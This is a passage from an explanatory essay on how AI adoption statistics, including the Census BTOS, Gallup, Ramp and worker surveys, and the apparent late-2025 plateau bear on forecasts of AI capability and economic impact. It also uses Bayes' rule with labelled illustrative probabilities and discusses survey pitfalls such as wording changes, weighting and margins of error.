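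Falling prices can raise revenue, but only if customers buy enough extra tokens. Kharazian reports that the average token price fell by 21% in a month, and that Ramp's customers bought enough extra tokens to increase their spending, after two months of almost no growth. A price cut also does less harm if the developer's own cost per token is falling, since research depends on the money left after the developer pays to serve its customers.

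### Training data and failures from real work

The data route may become more important as developers run out of text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens of text, compared with about 240 trillion in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Developers can train on the same text several times, but records of real work could add information the web lacks, such as how an experienced claims handler deals with an unusual file.

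Little direct evidence shows how much data from additional users improves a model. A new business customer adds no training data if its contract forbids the developer from training on its files. Developers can also pay experts to write examples, or train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most progress in algorithms helps models learn more from the data they already have. New data could improve the next model within months, but developers would still have the data that existing users supply if adoption grew slowly.

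The feedback route has better support, though mainly from individual cases. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, failed in hospitals in ways that internal tests hadn't revealed, and developers can't fix a failure until someone notices it.

A few customers can be enough to reveal a model's failures. If a model makes a particular serious mistake in one out of 10,000 insurance claims, it has to process about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of making that mistake at least once. A single large insurer could provide that many. But the mistake wouldn't show up in coding work, however many programmers used the model.

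The feedback AI developers get depends more on which industries use AI than on how many firms do. Engineering teams account for most business spending on AI, and AI developers also use their own models, so they learn quickly about failures in software and AI research but much less about failures in nursing homes. Customers may report a mistake in office work the same day, while it can take years to discover that AI has been pricing insurance badly. Weak adoption could therefore delay by years the broad capabilities that the economy needs, but hardly slow the automation of AI research.

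### How weak demand could help research

Developers need computing power both to serve customers and to do research, so a fall in demand could leave more for research. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing power for customers and 40 for research. If customers' use falls by a third, the developer can move 20 units to research, giving research 50% more computing power. If research computing power normally grows fivefold a year, that increase puts it about three months ahead of schedule.

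The developer also loses revenue. If that reduces later compute growth from fivefold to fourfold a year, the head start is gone after 1.8 years. A capability that needs 100 times today's compute then arrives after 3.0 years instead of 2.9, so the head start almost offsets the slower growth. If growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, the capability arrives after 4.6 years.

There may also be less computing power to move to experiments than the example assumes. Whitfill and colleagues cite a finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 already went to experiments. A wider slump would also help developers by leaving data centres with spare capacity to rent out cheaply. Companies with plenty of cash would benefit most, unless long contracts had already tied them to higher prices.

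### How long the delay could be

Only the funding route seems strong enough to delay capability in general by years, and even that delay might be modest. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate that a burst bubble could leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. Compute is expected to grow 200-fold to 400-fold by then, or roughly threefold a year, so losing two thirds of it would set developers back by about a year.

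A longer slump would cause a longer delay. If investment stopped growing in 2028 and stayed flat into the 2030s, capabilities that need far more compute than today's models could arrive several years later, unless AI had taken over much of the research by then. A forecaster who expects transformative capability in 2035 therefore has reason to push that date back if demand is weak in 2027, while one who expects it in 2028 has almost none. For both, total spending and investors' plans are more useful than the share of firms using AI, which could stay at 25% while research funding kept growing.

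## How far an adoption figure should move a timeline estimate

In autumn 2025, several measures of AI adoption stalled or fell, and commentators drew conclusions about AI's future from them. Most of the measures were rising again within months, so the episode is a good test of how much forecasters can learn from an adoption figure.

### The plateau of late 2025

*Is the AI bubble about to burst?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that AI use among companies with more than 250 employees had fallen from 13.5% to about 12% in two months, based on a moving average of the BTOS. Apollo, which had published a chart of these figures, wrote that the survey was "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies". beSpacific's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* reposted that passage.

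In November, The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom even as business adoption but workplace usage* reported more signs that adoption was levelling off. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the share of workers using generative AI had dropped from 46% in June to 37% in September. The share of working-age adults who used it at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year. Ramp's rate had also levelled off and stayed at 45% in November. Gallup then reported a total of 46% for the fourth quarter, up one point from the third, which prompted TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?*.

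Commentators disagreed about what the plateau meant. The Economist expected AI's economic pay-off to arrive "more slowly, more unevenly and at a greater cost" than the investment boom implied, which is a claim about the impact timeline. Kahn raised the possibility of an "AI winter", in which funding dries up, which would delay capability too. But he acknowledged that the dip might be temporary, because the share of firms expecting to use AI hadn't fallen. Pixel Envy's blog post *A Questionable A.I. Plateau* criticised the statistics but found a plateau plausible because today's AI tools, like interns, can be trusted with only so much work, which explains the plateau by missing capability.

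Others saw no plateau in the same Census data. UBS's *Rising AI adoption points to next phase of growth* called adoption steady, with the rate for all firms up from 9.2% to 9.7% in a quarter. Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) described it as "trending up, but not skyrocketing". Both covered all firms, most of which are very small, while Apollo covered only the largest.

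### What the plateau turned out to be

| Measure | Late 2025 | Most likely explanation | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, firms with 250 or more employees | 13.5% to about 12% | Sampling noise or the change of sample | About 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in early October, with the broader question |
| Hartley and colleagues, workers | 46% to 37% | Probably weighting, for the most part | Revised to the mid-to-high 30s for most of 2025 |
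| Gallup, workers | 45% to 46% | Real slowdown in new users | 53% in August 2026 |
| Ramp, customers | Flat at 45% | Real but short pause | 46.6% in December 2025 |

Roughly four of the six rounds in the moving average change over two months. With only about 440 large companies per round, chance alone could easily move the average by 1.4 points, even in a simple random sample. The actual fall was 1.5 points, and measuring from a peak makes a fall likely.

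The nine-point drop that Hartley and colleagues first reported is too large to be chance, since with about 4,200 respondents per wave, the margin of error for a change is about two points. But the figures have since changed. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, quotes an earlier version of the paper that put adoption at 43.2% in March and April 2025 and 45.9% in June and July. The July 2026 version gives about 30% for the end of March and the mid-to-high 30s for the rest of the year, so most of the peak has disappeared. The new version weights respondents by education, age and race, which may be the reason.

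Hartley and colleagues still find some decline in late 2025, and note that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" also fell. The drop in searches is weak support, because people who use a chatbot regularly have little need to search for it.

The daily-use figure is also doubtful. When Pixel Envy checked the source, the tracker showed 13.8% instead of 12.6%. With about 5,000 respondents per wave, the margin of error for a change in this share is about 1.3 points, so a rise from 12.1% to 12.6% could be noise, but a rise to 13.8% probably isn't. Allen reports that in the same survey, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs grew fastest in the quarter to November 2025, when commentators were announcing a plateau.

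The slowdown in Gallup's total was probably real, since the total had risen by five points in the previous quarter and the margin of error for a change is only about one point. But although few workers were starting to use AI, more were using it every day. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that daily use rose from 10% to 12%, which is more than the margin of error.

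The BTOS rate for all firms jumped that November mainly because of the question's new wording. Ramp quotes the Census Bureau's explanation that some respondents had at first answered "no", then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. With the new question, the rate grew slowly over the winter.

The evidence suggests that AI adoption grew more slowly for a few months, mainly among firms, but did not go into lasting decline. The recovery doesn't refute The Economist's forecast of a slower pay-off, because firms can adopt AI without becoming more productive. The funding drought that Kahn feared had not happened by late 2026.

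### Weighing a figure against two timelines

An adoption figure is evidence about a timeline only so far as it is likelier under one timeline than under another. If it is equally likely under both, a forecaster should ignore it, however striking it looks. Otherwise, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the figure if the timeline is short ÷ probability if it is long)

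Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do any office job by 2031 (a short capability timeline) and a 30% chance that productivity will be growing at four times its historical rate by 2035 (a short impact timeline). She then learns that the BTOS rate was 25% or less at the end of 2026. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Timeline | Belief before | Probability of 25% or less if short | Probability of 25% or less if long | Belief after |
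|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 40% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 35% |
| Impact | 30% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 17% |

For capability, she multiplies 0.40 by 0.70 to get 0.28, and 0.60 by 0.85 to get 0.51. Since 0.28 is 35% of the total, her belief falls only from 40% to 35%. The drop is small because she thinks friction could easily keep adoption low even if very capable AI is close. The same adoption figure nearly halves her belief in a short impact timeline, since a productivity surge by 2035 would require firms to start using AI widely quite soon.

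A forecaster who puts less weight on friction would revise their estimate more. If they put the probability of low adoption under a short capability timeline at 0.50 instead of 0.70, their probability of a short timeline would fall from 40% to 28%. Two forecasters can therefore accept the same survey result and both apply Bayes' rule, but disagree about how far the result should move their estimates.

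"25% or less" is also a crude description of the result. The rate for the two weeks to 1 November 2026 was exactly 25.0%, so a slightly higher rate would have fallen in the other category. The forecaster can do better by dividing the possible results into narrower ranges, again with invented probabilities.

| BTOS rate at the end of 2026 | Probability if capability timeline is short | Probability if it is long | Belief in the short timeline after |
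|---|---|---|---|
| Under 22% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 28% |
| 22% to 25% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 48% |
| Over 25% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 57% |

The first two rows add up to the earlier 0.70 and 0.85. Yet a rate of 24.5% raises her belief to 48%, while hearing only "25% or less" lowered it to 35%. The vaguer news could also have meant a very low rate, which would have favoured the long timeline. One way to judge whether 24.5% is high is to compare it with firms' own expectations. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months.

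The forecaster should write down her probabilities before the adoption figure comes out, because afterwards she could easily choose ones that support what she already believed. Her three possible beliefs after the release, weighted by how likely each result is, average 40%, the belief she started with. So if she expects the next release to shorten her timeline on average, she should shorten it now.

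### Four possible findings

The next table applies the rule to other kinds of news. Each ratio is invented and shows how many times more likely the finding is if the timeline is short than if it is long. The starting beliefs are again 40% for short capability and 30% for short impact.

| Finding | Capability ratio | Belief in short capability | Impact ratio | Belief in short impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
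| More firms adopt AI | 1.1 | 42% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Existing adopters use it more | 1.3 | 46% | 2 | 46% |
| AI does more work unattended | 2 | 57% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Firms give AI up because of poor results | 0.6 | 29% | 0.4 | 15% |

A rise in the number of firms using AI should hardly move the capability timeline, because a firm can become an adopter by paying for a model that came out years ago. It should move the impact timeline moderately, and more if adoption is reaching new industries. Ramp found that overall adoption was flat in November 2025 but still growing in retail, construction and manufacturing, where few firms had used AI.

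Heavier use by existing adopters is better evidence, because these firms have already seen what AI can do for them. If they are getting more work done, heavier use supports a shorter impact timeline fairly strongly. It supports a shorter capability timeline only modestly, because practice and lower prices also increase use. Spending on the most capable models may be more informative. Kharazian reports that the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of AI spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% a month earlier. One month's change means little, but if that share kept growing while cheap models improved, firms would probably be finding work that only the best models can do.

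A rise in unattended use should move the capability timeline most, because an insurer that stops checking every decision is relying on the AI to get them right. Friction mostly discourages unattended use, but an insurer under pressure to cut costs might stop checking before the AI is ready, so a forecaster also needs to know about errors. If AI settled three times as many claims without a person, and the share that later needed correction didn't rise, both timelines should shorten considerably. The evidence about capability would cover only work similar to insurance claims, though.

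When firms give up AI, their reasons should affect a timeline estimate more than how many of them do so. The Economist cites a poll in which 45% of executives said returns from AI had fallen short of their expectations and 10% said returns had exceeded them. If firms cancel because the AI makes too many mistakes, both timelines should lengthen. The Economist also suggests that managers may quietly drop AI because they fear for their jobs, in which case only the impact timeline should lengthen.

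Widespread abandonment could also delay capability gains by cutting off funding. Kahn compares the present with the 1980s, when large companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by people. Many companies found that these systems were expensive to maintain and often failed in messy real situations.

The BTOS adoption rate can hide how many firms stop using AI. If 3% of firms stop and 4% start, the rate rises by one point. Since the Census Bureau surveys the same firms repeatedly, it could count how many stop. The Bureau says its second AI supplement also asked firms that don't use AI why not. Those answers are more useful for forecasting capabilities than another estimate of the adoption rate.

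### How forecasters use adoption data

Several published forecasts of AI capabilities leave out adoption rates. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed in 2023 to disregard adoption, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) based their forecast on computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used research productivity. Leaving adoption out is reasonable for anyone who thinks friction would keep it low whether capabilities advance quickly or slowly, unless weak demand reduces research funding.

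The AI Futures Project used adoption data in 2025, but its scenario doesn't depend on wide adoption. A low national adoption rate would therefore be only weak evidence against the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor can treat slow adoption as support for their view that AI's impact will take a long time, but it gives them little reason to expect capable AI to arrive later.

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel cited AI developers' low revenue as evidence that their models can't yet match knowledge workers. This is strong evidence about AI in 2025, because revenue would be very unlikely to be so low if models were already that capable. But it does little to show when they will be. A forecaster who expects such AI in 2031 and one who expects it in 2045 would both have predicted low revenue in 2025.

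When AI adoption stalled among Ramp's customers, the company's lead economist wrote "I'm not calling it yet" on whether the bubble was bursting. He thought better use of existing models was more likely to restart growth than better models. Either could explain the 1.6-point rise in adoption in December 2025, which Ramp called the biggest monthly increase since April.

### Checking a new figure

Before changing an estimate, a forecaster should check that the new figure measures the same thing as the old one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to a March 2026 household survey. A different survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, and its figure rose by less than three points over the next four months.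 Comparing the 55% with the 41% would instead suggest a 14-point jump over that period.

Changes to a survey question can also make it harder to check a forecast or compare results over time. In September 2025, UBS predicted that the BTOS rate would reach 10% by the end of the year. The Census Bureau dropped the old question in November, so the 17% it reported under the new one neither confirmed nor refuted the prediction. Kemp notes that Gallup added a "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025 when asking whether an employer had introduced AI, so earlier answers aren't fully comparable.

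Adoption figures must also use the same weighting to be comparable. The Economist weighted the BTOS by employment and found that adoption fell one percentage point to 11%, while UBS counted every firm equally and found that it rose. A forecaster who compared an employment-weighted figure with an equally weighted one could mistake the difference in weighting for growth or decline.

A change between two separate samples of the same size has a larger margin of error than either figure alone. For a simple random sample of *n* respondents and a rate of *p*, it is about:

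1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For two BTOS rounds with 20,000 responses each and a rate near 24.5%, the margin of error on the change between rounds is 0.84 points. The rise from 24.2% to 25.0% in late October 2026 was therefore within that margin, even before allowing for weighting and the difference between panels.

It also matters whether a figure measures how many people use AI or how much they use it. Bick and colleagues found that at least 20% of workers use AI for more than 40% of their job tasks, but at least half use it for fewer than 3%. A headline based on the first result would make AI seem much more established at work than one based on the second.

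Finally, a second source adds evidence only if it has its own data. Kahn, beSpacific and The Economist all reported the dip among large firms from the same Census survey, and Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a poll of economists, then cited The Economist for signs of a slowdown. If such a dip has a probability of 0.50 under a short capability timeline and 0.60 under a long one, it should lower a 40% belief in the short one to 36%. A forecaster who counted the four sources as independent evidence would lower it to 24%.
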